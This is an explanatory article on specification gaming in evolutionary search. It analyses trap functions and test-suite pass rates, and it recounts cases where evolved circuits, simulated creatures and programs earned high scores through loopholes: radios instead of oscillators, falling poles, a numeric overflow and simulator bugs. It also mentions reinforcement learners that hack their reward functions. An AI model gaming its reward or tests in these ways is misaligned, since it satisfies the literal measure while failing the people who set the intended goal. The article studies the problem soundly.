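# Specification gaming in evolutionary search: how partial credit rewards structurally wrong solutions

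## Evolutionary search, fitness functions and the case for partial credit

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that keep a population of candidate solutions, score them, and make new ones by changing or combining those that scored well. A candidate can be a string of bits, a list of numbers, a circuit layout or a whole computer program (in that last case the method is called genetic programming). People specify how to score the candidates, but not how to solve the problem. On hard problems they usually give partial credit for incomplete solutions, because if every candidate scores zero, the scores don't show which ones to build on. But a candidate can earn partial credit with a method that could never fully solve the problem, and the search then uses it to make new candidates.

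### One generation, step by step

The textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?*, by Eiben and Smith, describes the general scheme as a loop. As a toy example, suppose the right answer is the hidden 8-bit string 10110010, a candidate's score is the number of positions where it matches that string, and the population is four random strings.

1. Score. The candidates 10010110, 00111010, 11001100 and 00110101 get 6, 6, 2 and 4.
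2. Select. The computer draws parents at random, with better odds for higher scores. Say it draws the two sixes. Weak candidates normally keep a small chance as well, since a search that is too greedy tends to get stuck on a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere.
3. Vary. Recombination joins the first two bits of the first parent to the last six of the second, which gives 10111010. Mutation then flips each bit of the child with some small probability. Say it flips none this time.
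4. Replace. The child scores 7 and takes the place of the weakest candidate, 11001100. The next generation starts from 6, 6, 7 and 4.

The loop runs until some candidate reaches the target score or the computing budget runs out. Most children are no better than their parents, so this one was lucky. Selection uses only the score, so how a candidate got its 6 doesn't affect its chance of becoming a parent.

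Reinforcement learning also uses trial and error to improve a numerical score, but it normally trains a single learner, which collects rewards as it acts and adjusts what it does in each situation. Poole and Mackworth explain in *Evolutionary Algorithms* that an evolutionary algorithm judges an agent's whole policy (its rule for choosing actions) after the agent has finished, while a reinforcement learner can learn after every action. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to give credit for incomplete work through extra rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping, while evolutionary search tends to include that credit in a single score for the finished candidate.

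### Scores and how candidates game them

The fitness function is the rule that gives each candidate its score; in reinforcement learning it is called the reward function. For a walking robot, an intuitive choice is the distance it covers before it falls (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, 2020). An all-or-nothing score is 1 for a complete solution and 0 for everything else. Partial credit is any score above the minimum for a candidate that has not done the whole task. When the candidates are programs, a common form of partial credit is the pass rate, the share of tests that a program passes.

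Eiben and Smith describe the fitness function both as a "heuristic estimation of solution quality" and as the definition of improvement. These descriptions are in tension because an estimate can be wrong, but the search has no second measure to check it against. Any error in the fitness function therefore becomes part of the goal that the search optimizes.

The result of such errors is called specification gaming. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, did much to popularise the term. In 2018 she merged several lists of cases into one and announced it in a post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She included both reinforcement learners that hack the reward function and evolutionary algorithms that game the fitness function, but only when their behaviours were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020)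 defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". By then the list held about 60 examples. In one, a simulated robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block over.

It is hard to say how often this happens, because the evidence consists mostly of collected stories. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes about digital evolution from 90 submissions. They judged that the most common source of surprise in the field was probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. This is an impression experienced people formed from stories submitted because they were surprising, so it can't be used as a rate. It is still current, however. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues,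 2026) added 26 more anecdotes from across machine learning, many of them about reinforcement learners and large language models.

### Nearly right and structurally wrong

Krakovna's phrase about suboptimal solutions reflects a distinction that is important for partial credit. Some incomplete candidates have a sound method with a small fault. Others are structurally wrong, because the way they earn their score would have to be replaced, not corrected, to reach a right solution. The flipped Lego block is structurally wrong, since no refinement of the flip will leave one block resting on another.

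A pass rate can rank a structurally wrong program above a nearly correct one. Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the five tests are an empty list, a list with one item, a list already in order, a list of two equal numbers, and the list 3, 1, 2. The first candidate sorts correctly but has a bug that drops the last item from its output. It passes only the empty-list test and scores 0.2. The second candidate does no sorting and returns its input unchanged, yet it passes four tests and scores 0.8. Adding ten shuffled lists to the tests lowers the scores to 1/15 and 4/15 but doesn't change the ranking.

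The example is contrived, but the scoring rule is in everyday use. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a current guide for users of AlphaEvolve (a system in which a language model writes the changes to each program), recommends a score of 0.8 for a candidate that passes four tests out of five, on the grounds that it is "close to correct".

How close a program is to a correct solution also depends on what edits the search can make. A programmer would fix the truncated list in seconds, but a search that swaps and deletes random pieces of code might need many generations to find the same edit. Closeness therefore depends on how many of the search's own steps separate a candidate from a correct solution, and on whether the programs along the way score well enough to survive.

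### Forty hidden bits

An all-or-nothing score gives wrong solutions no credit, but it can make the search very slow. Suppose the target is a hidden string of 40 bits, and the score is 1 for the exact string and 0 for anything else. There are 2^40 possible strings, about 1.1 trillion, and independent random guessing takes that many tries on average, or about half as many if no guess is repeated. At a million guesses a second, 1.1 trillion tries take nearly thirteen days.

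Now the score is the number of correct bits, and the search is about the simplest evolutionary search there is, with a single parent. At each step it copies the parent, flips each of the copy's n bits with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy scores no worse. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, proved that the expected number of steps to get every bit right is e n ln n plus smaller terms, where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 40, the main term is about 400. The smaller terms, which *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) lists with their constants, bring the total down to about 330.

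With m bits still wrong, the chance that a child repairs exactly one of them and changes nothing else is close to m/(en), so the wait for that repair is about en/m steps. The logarithm comes from adding up these waits as m falls to 1. Progress is quick at first, when roughly one child in four is an improvement, but the last bit alone takes about 107 steps. The gap between this search and blind guessing widens with longer strings. At 100 bits, the main term is about 1,250 steps, compared with 10^30 blind guesses.

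With only the all-or-nothing score, the same one-parent search does worse than guessing. All wrong strings tie, so the parent drifts, and about 37 per cent of the children are exact copies of their parent and test nothing new. Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer showed in 1999 that the search takes about 1.58 times 2^n steps, or 1.7 trillion for 40 bits, a result restated in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020). Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users in Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* rests on the same point, that a search cannot distinguish a near miss from a poor attempt when their scores tie.

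Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which the learner sees its current string and a target, flips one bit per action, and gets a reward of −1 until the two match. A deep Q-network, a standard method of the time, solved the task only for strings of up to 13 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues noted that a reward shaped to reflect closeness to the target would have solved it, but they instead replayed each failed attempt as if its final string had been the target, so that the attempt counted as a success. This method solved the task for strings of up to 50 bits without partial credit. In their robot-arm experiments, it learned better from all-or-nothing rewards than from shaped ones. Partial credit is therefore not the only solution, but the replay method works only where the learner can practise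 on many different goals and any state it ends in is a success at one of them. It does not help when the goal is a program that passes its tests, because a program that fails them provides no substitute goal.

The bit string is also an ideal case for partial credit, because each correct bit is part of the answer. A candidate with 39 of the 40 bits right is one flip from the solution, and no wrong method can score well. On less favorable fitness functions, the one-parent search can do far worse than blind guessing. Hwang and colleagues cite functions, built by Droste and others, on which it needs on the order of n^n steps, or about 10^64 for 40 bits.

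### Rewards for simpler functions in Avida

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, *Nature*, 2003) is a better-known demonstration, using a problem where the value of intermediate steps is less obvious. It reports experiments with Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Strictly speaking, Avida has no fitness function, since a program succeeds by leaving more copies. But the experimenters chose which tasks would make a program run faster, and those rewards served as a score.

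Each run began with 3,600 identical 50-instruction programs and lasted about 15,900 of the ancestor's generations. The starting programs could copy themselves but do nothing else useful. A program ran faster if it read in 32-bit strings and output the correct result of a logic function. The hardest of the rewarded functions was EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two input strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only logic instruction is *nand*, and EQU takes at least five *nand* operations in the right arrangement. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand was 19 instructions long.

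EQU multiplied a program's speed by 32. Eight simpler functions had smaller multipliers that rose with difficulty: 2 for NOT and NAND, 4 or 8 for four others, and 16 for NOR and XOR. A program that performed several functions got the product of their multipliers, but repeating a function earned nothing more. An output with even one of its 32 bits wrong earned no reward, so programs got credit for simpler functions only when those functions worked completely.

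| Functions that earned a reward | Runs | Runs that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The difference between the first two rows could be chance (p = 0.08), but the zero for the EQU-only populations could not be (p below 10^-8). These populations tested more distinct programs on average, 21.5 million against 12.2 million, so a shortage of attempts does not explain the zero. They tested more because their genomes stayed smaller and their generations shorter.

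The simpler functions helped because programs reused parts of them to perform EQU. In the run that Lenski and colleagues examined in detail, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. In each of the 23 successful runs, the parent of the first EQU program could already perform four to eight of the simpler functions. No single function was essential, since each was missing from at least one of those parents.

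Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a feature that could be built from useful simpler ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That seems a fair reply to a biologist, but the objection still matters to an engineer, because the Avida team knew in advance that one operator underlies all nine functions, while someone writing a fitness function for an unsolved problem has to guess which partial achievements the eventual solution will contain.

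Even with such well-chosen rewards, a program's score sometimes failed to reflect how close it was to performing EQU. In the run examined in detail, the mutation just before EQU appeared knocked out NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever carried that genotype, yet it was one mutation away from EQU. When the researchers reversed that harmful mutation in the program that first performed EQU, EQU disappeared too. Two other runs also passed through a harmful mutation that EQU needed. In 20 of the 23 runs, the step that finally produced EQU would also have lowered fitness without the large reward for EQU, mostly because it broke functions that already worked.

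So in an experiment that people rightly cite as a success for partial credit, a program one step from the goal scored less than half as much as its parent. Slightly stricter selection against low scores could have eliminated it. When does a higher partial score mean that a candidate is closer to a correct solution?

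## How added-up scores lead search away from the correct solution

In the Avida runs, the score occasionally fell just before a success. Under some scoring rules, this happens on almost every route to the solution, because small improvements in score lead away from it. Researchers call this property deception. The engineer David Goldberg analyzed it rigorously in *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions* (1989), for genetic algorithms, which are evolutionary searches that rely heavily on recombining strings. The standard example of deception is a function of four bits.

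### A four-bit trap

Suppose a four-bit string scores 4 if it is all ones, and otherwise scores 3 minus its number of ones, so 0000 scores 3 and 0111 scores 0. *A philosophical essay on life and its connections with genetic algorithms* (Lobo, 2004) uses this function to explain what a trap is. From any string other than 1111, changing a one to a zero raises the score, so small changes are rewarded all the way to 0000, the string furthest from the correct answer.

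A search that flips one bit at a time can reach 1111 only from a string with three ones, and those strings have the lowest score. From there, three of the four possible flips lead to a string with two ones, which scores 1 and is therefore also an improvement. A search that starts at random and takes the first improvement it tries will end at 1111 one time in eight and at 0000 the other seven.

Recombination spreads pieces of strings through the population, so its effect depends on how well strings with a given piece score on average. Eight of the sixteen strings start with 0, and their scores add up to 12. The eight that start with 1 add up to only 9, although 1111 is one of them. The same holds for larger pieces:

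| Number of bits fixed | Average score if they are all 0 | Average score if they are all 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Two | 2 | 1.25 |
| Three | 2.5 | 2 |
| Four | 3 | 4 |

Zeros look better in every comparison until all four bits are fixed together.

Suppose a large population contains all sixteen strings in equal numbers, and the computer draws parents in proportion to their scores. Because 1111 has the best score, its share rises from 6.25 per cent of the population to 19 per cent of the parents. But the share of ones at each position falls from 50 per cent to 43 per cent. If recombination then takes each bit of a child from a separately drawn parent, only 3.4 per cent of the children are 1111, a smaller share than at the start. Recombination that mixed the bits less would break up fewer copies of 1111.

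Longer traps are much harder to escape. On n bits, let the all-ones string score n and every other string score n − 1 − u, where u is its number of ones. From all zeros, the only improvement is to flip every bit at once. The one-parent search that needed about 330 steps to match a 40-bit string needs on the order of n^n steps here, which for 40 bits is the 10^64 mentioned earlier. Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved this in 2002. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* recounts that they also proved n^n is an upper limit for this search on any function of n bits, because a single mutation can turn any string into the best one with probability at least n^−n. The trap is therefore about as hard as a function can be for this search.

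The scores still contain enough information to solve the problem. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020) tests a variant of the one-parent search that ignores whether a score is high or low and keeps the candidate whose score has come up less often so far. Over 3,333 runs, it solved the trap in almost exactly the time it took on a plain count of correct bits. The difficulty therefore comes from treating a higher score as progress.

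### Ten traps in one string

Most practical scores add up several parts. Suppose ten four-bit traps are joined into a 40-bit string and their scores are added, so that a perfect string gets 40 and the all-zero string gets 30. A string with seven blocks right and one wrong bit in each of the other three scores only 28, even though it is three flips from perfect and the all-zero string is forty flips away.

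Once the one-parent search reaches all zeros, it can improve only by flipping all four bits of a block in the same step. It flips each bit with probability 1/40, so the chance of flipping a given block and leaving the other 36 bits unchanged is (1/40)^4 × (39/40)^36, or about one in 6.4 million. At first any of the ten blocks will do, but the last one takes 6.4 million steps on average, and the whole string takes roughly 16 million.

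That is still far fewer than the 1.7 trillion steps this search needs with an all-or-nothing score for the whole string, so credit for each completed block helps. The partial credit within blocks slows the search. If a block scored 4 when complete and 0 otherwise, incomplete blocks would drift at random until they reached 1111, one of only sixteen patterns, and the search would finish in about a thousand steps. In this example, removing the partial credit within blocks makes the search more than ten thousand times faster.

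Search time depends mainly on how many bits have to change together. In *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)*, Qiao and Gallagher (2024) proved that the one-parent search takes at most on the order of ln m × (mk)^k steps on m traps of k bits each. The block size k is the exponent, so the bound stays manageable when traps are small. *The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm Copes Well With Deception and Epistasis* (2020) gives a time of order n^3 for the same search on a function made of two-bit blocks. The search must complete the blocks from left to right, and in the block it is working on, 00 scores better than 01 or 10.

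Qiao and Gallagher were mainly interested in GOMEA, a search that recombines whole blocks. A random four-bit block is right one time in sixteen, so a fairly large population contains every right block somewhere, and the search only has to collect them. It copies one block at a time from another candidate and keeps the copy if the total goes up. Its running time grows as m^3 × 2^k. For ten blocks of four bits, this gives 16,000, compared with 5.9 million for the one-parent search, ignoring constant factors in both.

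The proof assumes that the search already has the correct grouping of the bits, which is a strong assumption for an unsolved problem. Qiao and Gallagher use three-bit traps to show what can happen when the grouping is wrong. The string 111 011 011 has one correct block and two blocks that are each one flip away from correct, and it scores 3. If the search treats the first six bits as a single unit, it can replace them with 000 000. The search then loses its only correct block, but the total rises to 4 because replacing the faulty block next to it adds more points than losing the correct one removes.

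Recombination also fails on traps when the candidates are program trees. *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* (Ondas, Pelikan and Sastry, 2005) compares genetic programming on two tasks. In the first, each correct symbol in a program earned credit separately, and the number of evaluations needed grew as a low-order polynomial in task size. In the second, symbols were scored in trap-like groups of three, and the number appeared to grow exponentially. The programs only list symbols, however, so the result is more about how trees recombine than about useful software.

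### Ten tests and two programs

A test suite can produce the same kind of reversal. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the suite has ten tests. Eight are easy because their lists are already in increasing order, and five of those lists contain only negative numbers. The two hard tests use shuffled lists of positive numbers in which the largest number is not last.

Program A returns the last item. It passes the eight easy tests and scores 0.8. Program B goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far, which is the right method, but it starts from 0 instead of the first item, so it returns 0 for any list of negative numbers. It passes three easy tests and both hard ones, and scores 0.5.

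Changing one starting value would make B perfect. A contains no loop or comparison, so fixing it would mean replacing it with a different program. The first edits toward that program would probably break what A already does, just as the first flips away from 0000 lower the score in a trap.

Suppose half the population are copies of A, half are copies of B, and mutation is rare. If the computer draws parents in proportion to their scores, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.6 per generation. After ten generations there are 110 copies of A for each copy of B. Tournament selection, another common rule, draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one. B becomes a parent only if both draws are copies of B, so B's share falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and then 1/256. In a population of 1,000, about four copies of B remain after three generations, and probably none after the fourth.

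B could still win if the right edit came in time. Over those three generations the tournaments choose B as a parent about 316 times. If one child in a thousand gets the edit, the chance that at least one of B's children gets it is 27 per cent. But this assumes B starts with half the population. A single B that appears after A has taken over will almost certainly leave no children.

The total omits the most useful fact about B, that it passes two tests A fails. Giving the hard tests more weight could make the total reflect this, since B overtakes A once each hard test counts for more than 2.5 easy ones. But someone would have to know beforehand which tests are hard. Two selection methods were designed to protect programs like B without that knowledge. Lexicase selection applies the tests one at a time in random order, and fitness sharing divides the credit for each test among the programs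 that pass it. A and B are invented, but researchers have measured similar reversals in language models that write code.

### Constant answers

A program can score well without looking at its input if most tests have the same answer. Suppose the task is to say whether a number is prime, and the tests are the numbers from 1 to 1,000. Only 168 of them are prime, so a program that always answers "no" scores 0.832. A program that runs a complete primality test but swaps its two answers scores 0, although swapping them back would make it perfect. A method that is right about 80 per cent of the primes and 80 per cent of the other numbers scores 0.8, which is also lower than the score for always answering "no".

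Finer scoring doesn't remove the problem. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of data, and commonly scores candidates by their average squared error. Suppose the true formula is y = x² and the data are spread evenly over x from −1 to 1. The candidate x² + 1 has the right form but an error of 1, while the constant 1/3 ignores x and has an error of about 0.09.

Linear scaling is a standard remedy for this fault. It fits the best multiplier and offset to a formula's output before scoring it, so x² + 1 would get a perfect score. It works because someone recognised that errors in scale and offset are harmless and stopped penalising them. The reversed primality test would need a different correction.

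### Almost-right parts that take over

Search can also get stuck on a formula that, unlike a constant answer, is right except for one part, because the population no longer contains what is needed to replace that part. *Thinking Outside the Template with Modular GP-GOMEA* (Harrison, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) describes this in a version of GOMEA for symbolic regression. The program estimates from the population which symbols belong together, copies those groups between formulas, and keeps a copy if the fit is no worse. In the modular version, a formula can also call smaller formulas as parts.

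One of Harrison and colleagues' five artificial targets was a sum of eight terms, sin(x1 + x0) up to sin(x8 + x0). They noticed that cos(x1 + x5) improves the fit almost as much as the correct term sin(x1 + x0). If a formula picks up the cosine term early, when the sine term isn't available, it can still collect the other correct terms, each of which raises its score, until only the cosine is wrong. By then, its descendants have spread the cosine through the whole population, and the symbols needed to build sin(x1 + x0) in that position have disappeared. The search copies what other formulas contain and mutates only numerical coefficients, so it can't bring the symbols back.

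Every step here except the first was a real improvement, unlike in a trap, and the final formula differs from the target in only one term. A search that could insert new symbols by mutation would have a chance of repairing it. Larger populations also help because they keep more of the original symbols, but they complete fewer generations in the same time.

Harrison and colleagues propose this explanation but did not track the cosine term as it spread. The explanation fits their results, because the modular version reached high average accuracy on this target but recovered the exact formula much less often than it did for two of the other four targets. These results would also fit a search that ran out of time, and they capped each run at six hours.

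### Partial scores that guide search well

Goldberg and others designed traps to defeat evolutionary search, so the traps are weak evidence of how common deception is. Many added-up scores work well. Wegener (2000), in *On the Expected Runtime and the Success Probability of Evolutionary Algorithms*, presents the proof that the one-parent search solves every linear function of n bits in an expected time of order n log n. A linear function gives each bit a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the bits that are 1. The result holds however unequal the weights are.

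This result covers functions in which a string further from the solution can score higher than a closer one. With four bits weighted 8, 4, 2 and 1, the string 1000 scores 8 and 0111 scores 7, although 0111 is one flip from the solution, 1111, and 1000 is three flips away. A search can therefore move from 0111 to 1000, further from the solution. The setback is small because each of the three remaining flips also raises the score. In the trap, by contrast, every single flip from 0000 lowers the score.

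So a score can rank two candidates in the wrong order without being deceptive, as long as the search can get from the higher-scoring one to the solution by steps that are reasonably likely and don't lower the score. In the ten-test example, B's lower score would do no harm if a series of small edits could turn A into a correct program without ever reducing the number of tests passed.

Search can also be hard without any deception, as it is with an all-or-nothing score. Wegener describes "long path" functions, which have no local optimum because every string except the best one has a neighbour with a higher score. The search still takes exponential time, because the rising path it follows is exponentially long. In the abstract of *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, Droste, Jansen and Wegener remark that several other researchers had not expected such a result.

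### The correlation between fitness and distance

Jones and Forrest (1995), in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed a number to predict whether a score will guide a search well. It is the correlation, across a sample of candidates, between each candidate's score and its distance from the best solution. For bit strings, the distance is usually the number of wrong bits. If higher scores are better, the ideal value is −1, because the score should rise as the distance falls.

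Jones treated a correlation of 0.15 or more as a sign that the score is misleading, and −0.15 or less as a sign that the problem is straightforward. Values in between usually meant a difficult problem, though he advised also looking at a plot of the data. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) notes that he chose these thresholds from experience with test problems. Jones and Forrest reported that the measure correctly classed some deceptive problems as easy and some non-deceptive ones as difficult, which supports the view that deception is only one source of difficulty.

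When the score is a plain count of correct bits, its correlation with the number of wrong bits is −1. For the four-bit trap the correlation is +0.34, and adding the scores of ten such traps leaves it unchanged. Without 1111, the correlation for a single trap would be exactly +1, because each additional wrong bit adds one point among the other fifteen strings. A random sample from a single 40-bit trap would almost certainly miss the all-ones string and therefore show a correlation of +1.

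The measure can fail on easy problems. When each bit has twice the weight of the next, as in 8, 4, 2 and 1, the correlation is close to −√(3/n). For more than 133 bits, the correlation falls inside Jones's middle band, although Wegener's result guarantees that the search stays fast.

*Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* (Altenberg, 1997) gives a more instructive counterexample. The best string is all ones, and a string scores well if it has few switches between 0 and 1. Altenberg adjusted the score so that it had practically no correlation with the number of wrong bits, and a plot of the two showed no pattern either. A genetic algorithm that used only crossover, which cuts two strings at the same point and exchanges their ends, still found the solution easily. With 24 bits, all 200 runs succeeded after an average of 56,300 evaluations, out of 16.8 million possible strings. With 50 bits,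 41 per cent of runs succeeded after sampling about a billionth of the possible strings.

The number of wrong bits was the wrong measure of distance for this search. Crossover can turn 11110000 and 00001111 into 11111111 in one step, but a search that flips single bits needs four changes, and the first lowers the score. When Altenberg ran the algorithm with mutation alone, it settled on these half-and-half strings and never found the solution. When he measured distance in crossovers instead of flips, the correlation between distance and score became clearly negative, correctly predicting that the search would succeed easily.

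Even with a suitable distance, calculating the correlation requires the best solution as a reference point. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) notes this limitation and adds that Jones and Forrest did not design the measure to capture neutrality, or stretches where changes leave the score the same. Someone designing a fitness function for an unsolved problem can calculate the correlation only on a smaller or already solved version, and then has to assume that the unsolved problem behaves the same way.

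## Evolved circuits, creatures and heuristics that earned credit for a by-product

In practical work, designers often can't score success directly, or have to give credit to candidates that are nowhere near it. They usually reward a sign that tends to accompany success, such as an output from an oscillator or feet off the ground in a jumping animal. This causes problems when a different kind of candidate can produce the same sign more easily, because the search will probably find that candidate first. Even a sign that is reliable among the candidates people have seen may be unreliable among the many unfamiliar ones that a search tries.

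### An oscillator experiment that produced radios

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell (2002), documents such a case in unusual detail, including the scoring formula. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a signal repeating 25,000 times a second. Conventional oscillators take their timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Lower frequencies need larger resistor or capacitor values, and large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell therefore gave the search ten transistors and no capacitors. An earlier experiment had shown that evolved circuits can get their timing from the small stray capacitances present in any real hardware.

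The transistors sat on a board of programmable switches. A computer set the switches for each candidate, waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle, and measured what the real circuit did. The experiment used no simulator, so a simulator bug can't explain what happened.

Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, because they do so only at precise operating points. Layzell first tried rewarding only the frequency and amplitude of actual oscillation, and the search had nothing to start from. So he added credit for the amplitude of any output at all, even noise. The score became

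a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25 − |25 − f|)

Here a is the average amplitude, f is the average frequency in kHz, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequency readings. The last bracket rewards closeness to the target, and the ratio rewards steadiness. A circuit at 60 Hz or below scored only a, which kept the 50 Hz hum of the British mains from counting as oscillation. The readings came from 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. A 25 kHz oscillator completes 50 cycles in that 2-millisecond window.

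The constant k belongs to the instrument that turned frequency into a voltage. It gave 3 volts at 25 kHz, so k is 0.12 volts per kHz and a perfect frequency was worth 3. If the amplitude also counted in volts, four circuits with invented readings would score as follows:

| Circuit | Credit for amplitude | Credit for frequency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise of 5 millivolts, too weak for a frequency reading | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
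| Amplified noise of 15 millivolts, readings from 2 to 20 kHz, average 8 | 0.015 | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| Relayed radio signal of 30 millivolts, average 20 kHz, ratio 0.9 | 0.03 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| True oscillator of 100 millivolts, steady at 25 kHz | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 |

At the start of a run, nearly every circuit resembles the one in the table's first row, and only small differences in output separate their scores. Layzell chose parents by rank, so even a few extra millivolts mattered, which favoured amplifiers. Once an output passed 10 millivolts, the instrument could read its frequency, and the circuit could start to score on the second part of the test. Noise scored little there because its frequency jumps about, so an amplifier could score far more by amplifying a steadier signal. In the table, the score rises from noise to a relayed signal mostly because the steadiness ratio increases from 0.1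 to 0.9.

When Bird and Layzell put an oscilloscope on some of the high-scoring circuits, they saw outputs of only 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. They concluded that these circuits seemed to be amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, which stayed stable long enough to score well in a 2-millisecond evaluation. The circuit board's metal tracks acted as the aerial and were connected to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. Many of the circuits that didn't oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand near. Bird and Layzell don't trace the ancestry of any one radio, so the order of steps given here is a reconstruction from the formula.

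Rewarding amplitude was reasonable because an amplifier is a step toward an oscillator, which is essentially an amplifier that feeds some of its output back into its input. With this reward, 10 of the 20 runs produced circuits that oscillated within 1 per cent of the target at 100 millivolts or more. They were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency. But every amplifier earned the reward, including the radios, whose oscillating output came from an outside signal instead of feedback. Better reception would never turn a radio into an oscillator. The search would have to replace the aerial with feedback, and the first attempts would probably lose the signal that earned most of the score.

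A good oscillator scores higher than a radio, as the last row shows. The radio was therefore a local optimum, like the all-zero string in a trap, and partial credit led the search there. The short window also contributed by hiding the wandering frequency. A one-second window would have exposed the radios, but it would have made the search more than a hundred times slower, because loading and testing a circuit took only about 8 milliseconds.

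Some of the circuits that did oscillate had a different fault. They stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, apparently because they were sensitive to tiny disturbances in their power supply. They started again if the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but not if it set the switches in a different order. These circuits did what Layzell wanted during the test, which covered only one set of conditions, so the fault had nothing to do with partial credit.

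### Tall bodies that scored as walkers and jumpers

The score for simulated creatures often measured only a misleading proxy for the intended behavior. Lehman and colleagues recount that in 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to find ways of moving across the ground, so he scored their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to get further.

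Height raised the score because a uniform pole that topples about its foot moves its centre sideways by half its height, so any extra height adds to the distance. Walking scores little until several joints move in the right order. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to fall before its movement counted. An all-or-nothing score would not have solved it, because a six-metre pole would have passed a three-metre threshold by falling over.

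Peter Krcah tried two ways of scoring how high evolved creatures jumped, and both had loopholes. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also a motionless tower that scored well by being tall. To close the first loophole, he instead measured the rise of the block that started closest to the ground. Some scores went up nearly tenfold, thanks to creatures with a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first, and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

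The new measure no longer rewarded standing height, but a long body could still earn credit by turning upside down. Measuring the gap between the ground and whichever body part was lowest at each moment would have given the somersault much less credit, since the head comes down as the foot goes up.

These cases differ from the radio because a true oscillator outscored the radios, but it is far from clear that the best jumper would outscore the best pole. A better jump adds a few centimetres, while a longer pole adds as much as the simulator's size limits allow. If the wrong behaviour has the highest score, someone has to change what the score measures, because protecting half-finished jumpers or running the search for longer doesn't help.

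### Errors in the simulator

Sometimes the measure is sensible but the simulator gives it wrong numbers. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. He wanted a quick, smooth stop, so the score penalised mechanical stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Lehman and colleagues explain that the evolved programs created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after its highest reading. The programs got a perfect score because zero force counted as no stress.

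Partial credit played no part in the overflow exploit, because a pass-or-fail test of the same simulated landing would also have passed these programs. The search was also fast, and nothing suggests that the programs went through partly correct ways of braking before they found the overflow.

Scores can also look normal when evolution exploits a simulator error. University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes a student's first experiment with evolved virtual robots. The best score started low, rose over the generations and levelled off, as it should in a healthy run. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot, which turned out to be using a bug in the physics simulation to fly away.

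### Maps of the underground that scored better than the truth

Proving that the fitness measure itself is wrong is usually hard, because nobody knows the right answer. *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999) reported a case from oil prospecting where the researchers did know the answer. Schoenauer and Sebag later explained what had gone wrong in *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*.

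Prospectors set off an explosion near the surface and record the echoes. To turn the echoes into a picture of the rock, they need to know how fast the waves travel in each part of it, and the search had to find those speeds. One way to score a candidate is to simulate the waves and compare the result with the recordings, but this is slow. Another score, called semblance, uses the fact that each piece of a rock layer sends echoes to several receivers at different distances. If the speeds are right, all those echoes put the layer in the same place, and semblance measures how well they line up. Semblance was about ten times faster to compute, and the geophysicists on the project considered it more robust.

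The recordings in the first realistic experiments were simulated from a known model of the underground. Schoenauer and Sebag call the results "disastrous" because some completely unrealistic models got better semblance than the true one. They mention slow layers sandwiched between very fast ones, which they say a first-year student would reject. Some wrong speeds make the echoes line up, just as the right ones do. Geologists could trust semblance because their common sense kept them from proposing absurd models, but the evolutionary search had no common sense to rule them out.

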